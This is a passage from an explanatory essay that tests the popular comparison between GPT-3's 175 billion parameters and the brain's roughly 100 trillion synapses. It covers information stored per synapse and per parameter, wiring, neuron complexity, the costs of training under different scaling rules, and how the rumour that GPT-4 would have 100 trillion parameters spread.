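Which synapses to count also depends on what the ratio is meant to show. People often cite GPT-3's small size as a reason to be impressed by what it can do. That calls for a comparison with the parts of the brain that people use for similar tasks. People also use the ratio to estimate how far AI still has to go to match people in general, and that estimate should include at least most of the cortex. Dividing 100 trillion synapses by 175 billion parameters and using the answer for both purposes makes GPT-3 look more efficient than it is, because the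 100 trillion includes synapses in the visual and motor cortex, and GPT-3 does not see or move.

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, tried a comparison by region in 2022. He treated each synapse as one parameter, started from 16 billion neurons in the cortex, and allowed 1,000 synapses for each, which makes 16 trillion. He then estimated the size of several parts of the brain:

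- **Language:** Broca's area and Wernicke's area, the two best-known language regions, take up 3 of the roughly 50 areas on the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann's map of the cortex, or about 6 per cent. Millidge gave them 400 to 700 million neurons and so 400 to 700 billion parameters.
- **Vision:** about 30 per cent of the cortex, or 3 to 5 trillion parameters.
- **Hearing:** about 7 per cent, or 700 billion to 1 trillion.
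- **Cerebellum:** 500 billion to 1 trillion.
- **Whole brain:** 10 to 30 trillion, from about 20 billion neurons outside the cerebellum, plus the cerebellum itself.

On these figures, the brain's language areas have only two to four times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters, and the whole brain has 57 to 171 times as many. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had already reached the scale of the language areas.

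Millidge's estimate for language is lower than his own assumptions imply. Six per cent of 16 billion neurons is 960 million, and at 1,000 synapses each that gives about 1 trillion parameters. His estimate for hearing, which has only a slightly larger share of the cortex, is about 1 trillion.

The 6 per cent share is rough. Brodmann's areas differ greatly in size, so 3 areas out of 50 need not occupy 6 per cent of the cortex. In most people, language depends mainly on the left hemisphere, and counting only that side would halve the share to 3 per cent. The share may also be too low, because GPT-3 could answer general-knowledge questions and do simple arithmetic, and people use other parts of the brain for these. Millidge acknowledged that the language areas do other work, such as controlling the movements of speech. He also complained that reliable figures for human brain regions were very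 hard to find, and his most detailed breakdown came from an atlas of the mouse brain.

The assumption of 1,000 synapses per neuron makes the largest difference. Millidge took it from the bottom of a range of 1,000 to 10,000 for pyramidal cells, the most common type of neuron in the cortex, because he thought other types probably have fewer synapses and he liked a simple round number. But the 6,940 that Tang and colleagues calculated is already an average over all the neurons of the neocortex, and the 2024 reconstruction gives about 9,500. For pyramidal cells alone, *Of mice and men* (2025) cites an estimate of 15,000 in people and 12,000 in mice. Millidge warned that his conclusions could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred, and his figure for synapses per neuron was too low by a factor of about nine.

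With 150 trillion synapses in the neocortex, the language areas' 6 per cent share is 9 trillion, about 51 times GPT-3's parameter count and 17 times PaLM's. On the same basis, vision would have 45 trillion synapses and hearing 10.5 trillion. Millidge took the close match between PaLM and the language areas as a sign that brains and language models get about the same ability from each parameter, but the corrected count removes that match.

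### The ratio under each choice

The table divides each count by GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, assuming that one synapse is equivalent to one parameter. The rows for the neocortex at different densities all use a volume of 590 cubic centimetres.

| What to count | Synapses | Synapses ÷ GPT-3's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Language areas, Millidge's estimate | 0.4–0.7 trillion | 2–4 |
| Language areas, Millidge's assumptions with the arithmetic corrected | 0.96 trillion | 5 |
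| Language areas in the left hemisphere only, 3% of 150 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 26 |
| Language areas in both hemispheres, 6% of 150 trillion | 9 trillion | 51 |
| Whole brain, Millidge's estimate | 10–30 trillion | 57–171 |
| Neocortex, at the density of the 2024 reconstruction | 86 trillion | 490 |
| Whole brain, the usual round number | 100 trillion | 571 |
| Neocortex, Danish estimate (rounded) | 150 trillion | 857 |
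| Neocortex, at 0.5 billion per cubic millimetre | 295 trillion | 1,690 |
| Neocortex, at 0.66 billion per cubic millimetre | 390 trillion | 2,230 |
| Whole brain, with 7,000 synapses wrongly given to every neuron | 700 trillion | 4,000 |
| Whole brain, top of the range often quoted | 1,000 trillion | 5,700 |

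## Is a parameter equivalent to a synapse?

Every ratio so far has counted one synapse as one parameter. The two are similar enough for an analogy, but that similarity doesn't establish how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. Finding that number requires comparing them property by property.

### How much a synapse can store

A number stored in n bits can have up to 2^n different values. Each of GPT-3's parameters usually takes up 16 bits, so it can have up to 65,536 values. A synapse has no fixed format, so the number of different strengths it can have depends on how precisely the brain sets them.

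Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured that precision with an experiment that nature had already set up. Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals. Both synapses have then had the same history of incoming signals and of activity in the receiving cell. If experience sets the strength of a synapse precisely, the two should be equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is. The researchers worked in four steps:

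1. They reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus, a region that helps to form new memories, from electron microscope images. The block was 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre and contained 449 synapses.
2. They measured the spine heads of 287 of these synapses. A spine is a small bulge on a dendrite where a synapse sits, and the size of its head is closely related to the strength of the synapse.
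3. They compared ten pairs of synapses that shared both an axon and a dendrite, plus seven pairs from two other rats. The typical variation within a pair was 8.3 per cent of the average volume.
4. They calculated how many sizes an observer could tell apart. With that much variation, two sizes have to differ by about 17 per cent for an observer to judge correctly 69 per cent of the time, a common standard in studies of perception. The largest heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest, and about 26 steps of 17 per cent fit into that range.

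Twenty-six sizes correspond to 4.7 bits, because 2^4.7 is about 26. A stricter standard of 76 per cent gave 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits, so the choice of standard makes little difference.

In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, from the same group, reanalysed the hippocampal block without assuming any such standard. They sorted the spine heads into bins as wide as the typical difference within a pair and found 24 distinguishable sizes, with a standard error of 5.4. If synapses used all 24 sizes equally often, each would store 4.59 bits, but some sizes are more common than others, which lowers the figure to 4.1. Because most of the data are the same, the agreement with the earlier estimate shows that the result holds under a different method, but not that it holds for other brains. *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation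 of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus*, a 2022 preprint by Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, had reported that capacity differs between parts of the hippocampus and changes after long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse through use.

Applying the 2015 figure to people means assuming that a synapse in the human cortex is as precise as one in a rat's hippocampus. On that assumption:

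- 100 trillion synapses × 4.7 bits = 470 trillion bits, or about 59 terabytes.
- 175 billion parameters × 16 bits = 2.8 trillion bits, or 350 gigabytes.

The brain then holds about 170 times as much information as GPT-3, instead of 571 times. Using 4.1 bits per synapse lowers the ratio to 146.

In use, a synapse is even less precise than this. When a pulse arrives, the sending cell often releases no chemical at all, whereas a GPT-3 weight contributes its exact stored value every time. A strong synapse differs from a weak one partly in how often it releases, so the receiving cell can get an accurate measure of a synapse's strength only by averaging over many pulses. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that releases half the time needs 145 pulses to match the precision they had found in the spine heads, which takes about two and a half minutes at one pulse per second. A synapse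 that releases one time in ten needs 1,306 pulses, or nearly 22 minutes.

### How much of its 16 bits a parameter uses

The correction from 571 to 170 assumes that GPT-3 uses all 16 bits of each parameter, which it almost certainly doesn't. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models built like GPT on strings of random tokens. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them, and the improvement in its predictions measures how much it has stored. As the researchers gave each model more strings, the total amount it stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Raising the precision of the parameters from 16 bits to 32 increased the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

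Other tests give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people and measured how many facts, such as birthdays and employers, the models could reproduce. They found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter across many model sizes and designs. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the results of Morris and colleagues with those of Allen-Zhu and Li into a range of 2 to 4 bits. The result depends on the task as well as the model. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), models that had to memorize random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

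At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 would hold about 79 gigabytes. The brain's 59 terabytes would be about 750 times as much, a larger ratio than the 571 synapses per parameter from the plain count. This is a long extrapolation, since GPT-3 has about 25,000 times as many parameters as the largest model for which Morris and colleagues list a capacity, which had 6.9 million. Still, capacity grew roughly in proportion to size over the range they tested, and nothing in their measurements suggests that larger models come close to using all 16 bits of each parameter.

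The figure of 4.7 bits per synapse needs a similar correction, because it describes how finely the brain can set a synapse's size, and a brain may be able to retrieve much less. In standard mathematical models of memory, neurons store patterns by strengthening the connections between cells that are active together, and recall them by firing in response to part of a pattern. Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014), in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, point out that the capacity of such models has a theoretical limit even if their synapses are infinitely precise. In the best-known version, whose synapses are either on or off, the limit is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.7 bits per synapse. With 0.7 bits per synapse and 3.6 per parameter, the ratio of the brain's capacity to GPT-3's falls to about 110.

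Extra precision may therefore matter as little in brains as it does in language models. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated that synapses with only a few possible strengths can store about as much information as synapses with a continuous range, provided that each neuron has fewer than a certain number of synapses, which is comparable to the number in real neurons. But nobody has measured retrievable information in a living brain as Morris and colleagues did in language models. The theory is also incomplete. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) offers a framework for calculating the information in a network's connections, on the grounds that none existed, and it applies to idealized networks that learn by strengthening connections between active cells.

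### Which synapses exist

A brain also stores information in which neurons are connected. In most of the cortex, only a small fraction of neighbouring neurons connect directly, and experience affects which ones do. Suppose a neuron has 10 synapses and could have formed them with any 10 of 100 neighbours. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the 10 neighbours, so the choice carries 44 bits, or 4.4 bits per synapse, even if all the synapses are equally strong.

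GPT-3's designers fixed which units connect to which before training. Training can push a weight close to zero, which has much the same effect as removing the connection, but the parameter still counts towards the 175 billion. The brain's total does not include missing synapses, so on this point a straight count understates the brain's size relative to GPT-3.

The amount of information in the wiring depends on how many places a synapse could have formed. Axons pass close enough to dendrites to form a synapse at three to nine times as many points as actually have one, depending on the area of the cortex. If synapses formed independently at each of these points, the pattern of connections would carry 2.8 to 4.5 bits per existing synapse. The strength of a synapse carries about as much, for a total of 7.5 to 9.2 bits. The true figure for wiring is probably lower, because an axon often passes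 the same neuron at several points, and a synapse at any of them would connect the same two cells.

Some comparisons go much further and count the full address of the neuron a synapse connects to as information stored in that synapse. Identifying one neuron among 20 billion takes 34 bits. But an axon can't reach most of those neurons, so most of the addresses were never possible. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) estimates the storage needed to record every synapse in a human brain, and finds that it depends on whether the record includes only which cells are connected or also the synapses' locations and sizes. A complete record would include many details that learning never determined.

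Adult brains do change their wiring. Researchers who repeatedly photographed the same dendrites in living animals saw some spines last for months while others appeared or vanished, at a rate that depended on the animal's experience. Knoblauch and colleagues modeled how much such changes could add to memory. In their model, each possible location for a synapse is empty or holds either a weak or a stable synapse. The network removes weak synapses that no memory needs and tries new ones elsewhere, so its synapses gradually move to where they are useful. In a small example, pruning reduced 49 synapses to 28 without affecting recall, so each remaining synapse stored 1.75 times as much information.

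In larger simulations, networks that could not rewire lost their old memories after learning too many new ones, while networks that could rewire kept the old memories but gradually became worse at learning new ones. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that wiring may store far more than the strengths of connections do. But their evidence comes from a simplified model, and nobody has shown that the brain's rewiring is as well directed as the model's.

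The table applies these figures to 100 trillion synapses and GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

| Bits per synapse | Bits per parameter | Brain's information ÷ GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (limit in the simplest memory models) | 3.6 (memorized random tokens) | 110 |
| 4.7 (distinguishable sizes) | 16 (storage format) | 170 |
| 7.5–9.2 (sizes and wiring) | 16 (storage format) | 270–330 |
| 4.7 (distinguishable sizes) | 3.6 (memorized random tokens) | 750 |
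| 7.5–9.2 (sizes and wiring) | 3.6 (memorized random tokens) | 1,200–1,500 |
| 4.7 (distinguishable sizes) | 2 (facts in biographies) | 1,300 |
| 4.7 (distinguishable sizes) | 0.8 (memorized random labels) | 3,400 |

### How often each one is used

A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text. GPT-3 can take in up to 2,048 tokens at once, so it can use each weight up to 2,048 times in a single pass. A synapse connects two particular cells and carries signals only between them.

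This difference is largest in vision. Many image-recognition networks slide small filters across the picture. For example, a filter that detects vertical edges might have 3 by 3 weights, and the network applies the same nine weights at each of about 50,000 positions in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The brain needs separate edge detectors for each part of the scene, so the same work would take about 450,000 synapses. For tasks like this, one parameter can do the job of tens of thousands of synapses, so the number of synapses in the visual cortex greatly overstates how large an artificial network needs to be.

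The same correction is much smaller for language. People read or hear words one after another, so the brain can reuse its language circuits over time much as GPT-3 reuses its weights over positions. GPT-3 processes many positions in parallel, which makes it faster but doesn't let it use fewer parameters than a network that reads in sequence. Weight reuse is therefore a weak reason to shrink the ratio for GPT-3, which works only with text.

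Synapses are also idle most of the time. Neurons in the cortex fire on average about 0.1 to 2 times a second, and a person reads a token in about a quarter of a second, so an average synapse receives 0.025 to 0.5 pulses per token. Most synapses therefore play no part in processing a given token, whereas GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every token. Across 100 trillion synapses, 2.5 trillion to 50 trillion pulses arrive while a person reads one token, which is 14 to 290 times GPT-3's parameter count.

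Idle synapses do no computation, but they still store something, so whether to leave them out depends on the purpose of the comparison. Most parameters in a mixture-of-experts model are also idle at any given time. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such a model, with 32 experts and only 8.8 per cent of its parameters in use at a time, could store only 1.3 times fewer facts than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. Branwen's complaint that most parameters in these models do little therefore seems too harsh when applied to storing facts. By the same reasoning, a comparison of stored knowledge should include the brain's idle synapses.

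### Changes within seconds

GPT-3's parameters stay fixed while it processes a text. It temporarily stores intermediate results, which are discarded when it starts on another text. For each token, it stores two lists of 12,288 numbers in each of its 96 layers. A full input of 2,048 tokens produces about 4.8 billion stored numbers, less than 3 per cent of the parameter count.

A synapse has both a long-term strength and a temporary one. During a burst of pulses, it can become more likely to release its chemical, or it can run short of the chemical and become less likely to release it. It recovers within seconds or minutes. Some researchers compare these changes to a model's working memory of its context, and a few count the temporary state as an extra parameter. If every synapse held one independent temporary value, the brain's working state would have 100 trillion numbers, about 20,000 times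 as many as in GPT-3's.

The short-term states of different synapses are probably far from independent. Each depends mainly on how often the sending neuron has fired in the last few seconds, and thousands of synapses on the same axon share that history. The number of separate histories is closer to the number of neurons, 86 billion, which is about 18 times the 4.8 billion intermediate results that GPT-3 stores. These fast changes give synapses an ability that parameters lack, but they correspond to GPT-3's intermediate results, so counting them with learned parameters would mix temporary states with learned values.

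One synapse could be equivalent to several parameters if learning could separately set properties such as its strength, its speed of recovery and its sensitivity to different chemicals. But Bartol and colleagues found that the volume of the spine head, the area that receives the chemical and the number of packets of chemical waiting on the other side rise and fall together, so one number describes most of the variation in a synapse's physical features. The width of the spine's neck is a possible exception. It was nearly the same within pairs of synapses that shared a history but only weakly related to the size of the head, which suggests that the brain may adjust it separately. Two numbers per synapse are therefore plausible, but five or ten would need better evidence.

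### The cell around the synapse

A real neuron is far more complex than an artificial one, which calculates a weighted sum. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine (2025) that neurons are "so much more than just nodes", since they are living cells with their own DNA and internal machinery. How this affects the comparison depends on whether the machinery amounts to extra parameters.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how complicated one neuron is in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They fed many patterns of incoming signals to a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal cell from the fifth layer of the cortex and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the firing to within a thousandth of a second. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict it well.

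Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, a channel that opens only when the chemical signal arrives at a part of the membrane that other inputs have already excited. Neighbouring synapses that are active together therefore have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects, so each branch of a dendrite can respond to particular combinations of inputs. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

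The result shows that a biological neuron performs a more complicated calculation than the artificial unit named after it, which increases the computation needed to copy a brain cell by cell. People often go further and cite it as evidence that one biological neuron is equivalent to a whole deep network, and that the brain is correspondingly larger than its synapse count suggests.

We can infer much less from this result about how many parameters the brain has. The network had to learn the electrical behaviour that cells of this type share, and one set of weights could in principle describe that behaviour for all of them. The differences that experience creates between cells are still mainly in the strength and position of their synapses. Because a neuron's branches respond to combinations of inputs, the position of a synapse matters more, which adds to the information in the wiring. A neuron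 may also adjust properties such as its firing threshold, but even five such numbers per neuron would be negligible beside its thousands of synapses.

The experiment also measures only how hard it is for one kind of system to imitate another. Living neurons would need a large circuit to reproduce the exact arithmetic of a single artificial unit, but that would not show that the unit is more capable than a neuron. Beniaguev and his colleagues were imitating a simulation, which leaves out whatever its builders did not know or include.

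### How each one learns

Neural networks are usually trained with backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each parameter. It starts with the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, so the adjustment to each weight depends on all the weights between it and the output. A synapse has no known access to that kind of information. It can respond to the activity of the two cells it joins and to chemicals that the brain releases widely, such as dopamine. Most neuroscientists think the brain does not use backpropagation, at least in this form, though some have proposed circuits that might approximate it.

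It is hard to say how many of the brain's synapses learning has made useful. If the brain's learning method can't tell which synapse caused an error, it might leave many of them close to their random starting values, and the effective count would be well below 100 trillion. GPT-3's parameters also started out random, but training adjusted all of them towards the same goal. However, evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve the brain's method, which may work as well as backpropagation through a different mechanism.

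The paired synapses provide some evidence that strengths are not mostly random. Bartol and colleagues also looked at 127 pairs that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, and so had different histories on the receiving side. Their sizes matched no better than those of synapses chosen at random, typically varying by 39 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for pairs that shared both an axon and a dendrite. Size therefore seems to follow the joint history of the two cells closely, but that doesn't mean each adjustment makes the animal more capable.

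The genome is too small to specify the strengths of the brain's synapses. It has about three billion base pairs, each storing at most 2 bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes in total. By the estimate of 59 terabytes, the synapses store tens of thousands of times more. Nearly all the detail must therefore come from experience or from chance during development. In this respect synapses are a better match for trained parameters than genes are, although some writers prefer to compare training with evolution.

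How much knowledge a parameter stores also depends on training. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits applies only when the model encounters each fact about 1,000 times. After 100 encounters, the figure fell to 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, the capacity for useful facts fell further, to about 0.05 bits per parameter. Putting a special marker before the useful passages recovered most of the loss. GPT-3 learned mainly from web pages of very mixed quality, so its parameters may hold much less useful knowledge than they could. If the useful knowledge stored per parameter can vary fortyfold within one design, no single ratio of parameters to synapses can hold for every network.

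### Networks with equal counts

Another way to test the equivalence is to compare what an artificial network and a brain can do when they have the same number of connections. *Persia* (2021) describes software for training recommender models, the programs that choose which videos or products to show people. Using Google's cloud, the engineers showed that the software could scale up to a model with 100 trillion parameters, which matches the usual estimate of the number of synapses in the brain. They did not claim that a model of that size would be more intelligent.

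A recommender model can be so large because nearly all its parameters are in lookup tables. These tables have a row of numbers for each user and each item, and training adjusts a row whenever that user or item appears again. With 128 numbers per row, a table for one billion users has 128 billion parameters, almost three-quarters as many as GPT-3. To make a recommendation, the model fetches a few rows and passes them through a much smaller network. Adding another billion users doubles the table but gives the model no information about existing users.

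By parameter count alone, people could build a brain-sized model in 2021, though it would have been a video recommender. Nobody took this as a sign that human-level AI had arrived, which shows that people who make the comparison don't believe that any 100 trillion parameters would be enough. They mean parameters in a network that learns general patterns from varied experience, as GPT-3 does. That restriction is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on the network's design and training as well as its size, and the synapse count doesn't measure either.

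Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the comparison to a cat's brain and reached a sceptical conclusion. In remarks to the Observer in February 2024, which Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes, he estimated that a house cat has about 800 million neurons with 2,000 synapses each, or 1.6 trillion synapses in all. He treated synapses as equivalent to parameters and said that the largest language models had about as many. The article mentioned a report that GPT-4 consists of eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. By LeCun's estimate, GPT-3 has about a ninth as many parameters as a cat has synapses.

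LeCun assigned the same number of synapses to every neuron. The same mistake produced the figure of 700 trillion synapses for the human brain, but it matters little here because he chose a low number. If a cat, like a person, has about a fifth of its neurons in the cortex and each of those has 7,000 synapses, the total is about 1.1 trillion. It is therefore plausible that a cat has roughly as many synapses as the largest models of 2024 have parameters, which makes them a rough match if one synapse equals one parameter.

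LeCun thought a cat was smarter than any of these models, so he took the match to mean that they lacked something other than size. But if a synapse is worth ten parameters, perhaps because of its wiring, a cat's brain is still about ten times larger than the models, and size could explain their shortcomings. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. It also isn't obvious that the cat is smarter, because a language model can explain a contract or write a program, while a cat can leap onto a narrow fence and catch a bird.

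A commenter on Language Log's *LLMs, cats, and fig trees* (2026) raised a third possibility, that the number of synapses matters less than the training, since cats learn from the real world and language models learn from what people have written on the internet. If so, a language model with as many parameters as a cat has synapses would not behave like a cat even if a parameter were exactly equivalent to a synapse, and one with 100 trillion parameters would not necessarily behave like a person.

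## Was a brain-sized model only a few scale-ups away?

GPT-3 was about 1.3 scale-ups away from 100 trillion parameters. But developers pay for training compute, which depends on the amount of training text as well as the model's size. A brain-sized model, 571 times larger than GPT-3, might need no more text than GPT-3 did, ten times more, or thousands of times more, and its cost differs enormously between these cases.

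### What 100 trillion parameters would cost to train

Training a dense model such as GPT-3 takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used this rule to calculate GPT-3's training compute in the paper that introduced the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They ignored the attention operation, which typically adds less than 10 per cent. Training a model with 100 trillion parameters would take about 6 × 10^14 FLOP per token.

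The lowest-compute assumption is that the model reads the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3. Training then takes 6 × 10^14 × 3 × 10^11 = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 571 times GPT-3's compute. The $2.6 billion estimate in *GPT-3 vs Human Brain* is based on this linear scaling with parameter count.

OpenAI's own researchers had found that developers should train larger models on more text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times as much compute should build a model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

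By this rule, a model 571 times larger than GPT-3 needs 571^(1/0.73), or about 6,000, times the compute. That is 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP to train on 3.1 trillion tokens. This estimate scales up from GPT-3. The constants Kaplan and colleagues fitted give a lower figure, somewhat under 10^27 FLOP, because by their formula GPT-3 was already small for the compute used to train it.

The same paper contains a more demanding rule, meant to prevent overfitting, in which a model too large for its text memorizes it and gets worse at predicting anything new. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the amount of text should grow as model size to the power 0.74. Compute then grows as size to the power 1.74, the figure Finnveden used in his extrapolation. Under this rule, a brain-sized model would need 33 trillion tokens and 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

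Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This rule, called the Chinchilla rule after the model they built to test it, requires much more compute. A 100-trillion-parameter model would read 2,000 trillion tokens, so training it would take 6 × 10^14 × 2 × 10^15 = 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP. The largest model for which the paper gives a figure has 10 trillion parameters and would take 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. The two figures are consistent, since ten times the parameters and ten times the text take a hundred times the compute.

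The table compares the four results. The dollar figures are scaled up from the $4.6 million estimate for GPT-3 and are not adjusted for the fall in the price of computing since 2020.

| How much text the model reads | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute ÷ GPT-3's | Cost at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as GPT-3 | 300 billion | 1.8 × 10^26 | 571 | $2.6 billion |
| Kaplan's best use of compute | 3.1 trillion | 1.9 × 10^27 | 6,000 | $28 billion |
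| Kaplan's rule against overfitting | 33 trillion | 2 × 10^28 | 63,000 | $290 billion |
| Chinchilla rule | 2,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10^30 | 3.8 million | $18 trillion |

All four figures describe a model of the same size, but the highest is about 6,700 times the lowest. By comparison, the disputed range for the brain's synapse count, 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, changes the number of parameters by a factor of ten.

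The compute needed for a scale-up also depends on the scaling rule. Making a model 117 times larger takes 117 times as much compute if the amount of training text stays fixed, about 680 times as much under Kaplan's compute-optimal scaling, and about 13,700 times as much under the Chinchilla rule, where compute rises with the square of model size. So 1.3 scale-ups is a short distance only if larger models need little extra text.

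### What the $2.6 billion model would have been like

Someone could still have chosen the cheap option and trained 100 trillion parameters on GPT-3's text. A formula from Kaplan and colleagues shows roughly what they would have got. With size N and text D, both counted in trillions, it predicts

loss = [(88 ÷ N)^0.8 + 54 ÷ D]^0.095

For GPT-3, N is 0.175 and D is 0.3. The size term is 145 and the text term is 180, and together they give a loss of 1.73, which matches the result of Branwen's formula. With 100 trillion parameters, the size term falls to 0.9, the text term stays at 180, and the loss is 1.64. Making the model 571 times larger lowers its prediction error by only about 5 per cent, because most of the remaining error comes from the shortage of text.

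Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with a different shape, in which loss is 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28, where N and D are now plain counts of parameters and tokens. It predicts a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3 and 1.95 for a brain-sized model that reads the same text. The two teams' losses are not comparable because they were measured on different text, but the improvement is small in both cases. The same formula predicts 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters that reads 1.4 trillion tokens, so that model would match the brain-sized one with less than a thousandth of the parameters.

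Both formulas are being applied to models far larger than those they were fitted to, so the second decimal place means little. Kaplan and colleagues warned that their two rules for how much text to train on conflict, because the best use of compute supplies less text than a large model needs to avoid overfitting. They calculated that the conflict becomes serious at about 1 trillion parameters, give or take an order of magnitude, and expected their laws to break down at or before that point. A brain-sized model would have a hundred times as many parameters.

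The formula from Kaplan and colleagues includes a constant of 88 trillion parameters, which could mislead because it happens to be close to the usual synapse count. They note that the constant depends on how the software divides text into tokens and has no fundamental meaning.

### The largest training runs since GPT-3

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 1,600 times as much as GPT-3's.

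The compute in Fridman's estimate is no longer out of reach, since xAI used nearly three times as much to train Grok 4. Training a brain-sized model would take about four times Grok 4's compute under Kaplan's rule, or less than a year of growth at the recent rate. Under the Chinchilla rule it would take 2,400 times Grok 4's compute, or nearly five years of fivefold annual growth. Counting from Grok 4's release, that points to 2030, but only if spending on chips keeps rising as fast as it has.

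Besides more money and chips, a brain-sized model would need about 6,700 times as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on, according to the Chinchilla rule. By the same rule, even a model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, which Hoffmann and colleagues thought was far more than anyone used at the time.

Companies had enough compute to train a brain-sized model using the plan that needed the least compute, but none is known to have done so. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that each took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, over 30 times as much as GPT-3. Their developers mostly used the extra compute to train on more text.

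### From GPT-1 to "brain-scale" machines

In 2020, parameter counts did seem to be quickly approaching the brain's synapse count. Brown and colleagues list the sizes of successive language models: about 100 million parameters in 2018, then 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and, early in 2020, 17 billion. GPT-3 was ten times larger than the last of these. Extending that trend for another two or three years would have given 100 trillion parameters.

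Dense models soon fell behind the trend. Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, in October 2021, and Google's PaLM followed in April 2022 with 540 billion. Dense models had grown about threefold in the two years after GPT-3, whereas GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, released little more than a year before it. Models of this size were already hard to train. According to *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), Megatron-Turing NLG ran on 4,480 graphics processors, the chips used to train most neural networks.

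Developers had also been holding the amount of training text fixed. In Hoffmann and colleagues' table of the large dense models of the time, three models with 175 billion, 178 billion and 280 billion parameters were all trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on 270 billion, slightly less than GPT-3. Fridman's assumption that cost rises in proportion to size was a fair description of what companies were doing in 2020 and 2021.

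Mixture-of-experts models kept total parameter counts rising. Such a model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so adding experts raises the parameter count but leaves the compute per token almost unchanged. Google's Switch Transformer reached 1.6 trillion parameters this way in January 2021, and Wu Dao 2.0, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, reached 1.75 trillion that June. *A Roadmap for Big Model* reports that Alibaba trained M6, a model with a trillion parameters, on only 480 graphics processors. That is about a ninth as many as were used to train Megatron-Turing NLG, which has about half as many parameters.

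Hardware makers and supercomputer teams then began to compare the size of their models to the brain. In August 2021 the chip company Cerebras announced technology for "brain-scale neural networks" of 120 trillion parameters. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told VentureBeat (2021) that a cluster of 192 of its computers would support networks of that size, and that the largest networks could now grow a hundredfold. But Cerebras had tested the system with synthetic parameters and had not trained a model that large.

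*Dive into Big Model Training* (2022), a survey, gives an even larger figure, 174 trillion parameters for BaGuaLu, which it says rivals the number of synapses in the brain. BaGuaLu is a system for training mixture-of-experts models on a Chinese supercomputer. Its engineers showed that the machine could handle a model of that size, but they did not train a language model that large to a useful level. BaGuaLu and the recommender model with 100 trillion parameters showed that computers can store and update about as many parameters as the brain has synapses, but they offer no evidence about what such a network could learn.

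### The rumour about GPT-4

The belief that OpenAI itself was about to build a brain-sized model came largely from the Cerebras announcement. In Wired's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, published the same month, Feldman said, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," and added that it would not be ready for several years. His claim was second-hand, and he had a commercial reason to expect very large models because he was selling machines for training them.

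Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contradicted the claim at a later question-and-answer session, but it kept spreading. By the winter of 2022 people were sharing pictures of a small GPT-3 beside a gigantic GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* (2023) reproduces one popular post, which gave their parameter counts as 175 billion and 100 trillion and predicted something "absolutely mindblowing".

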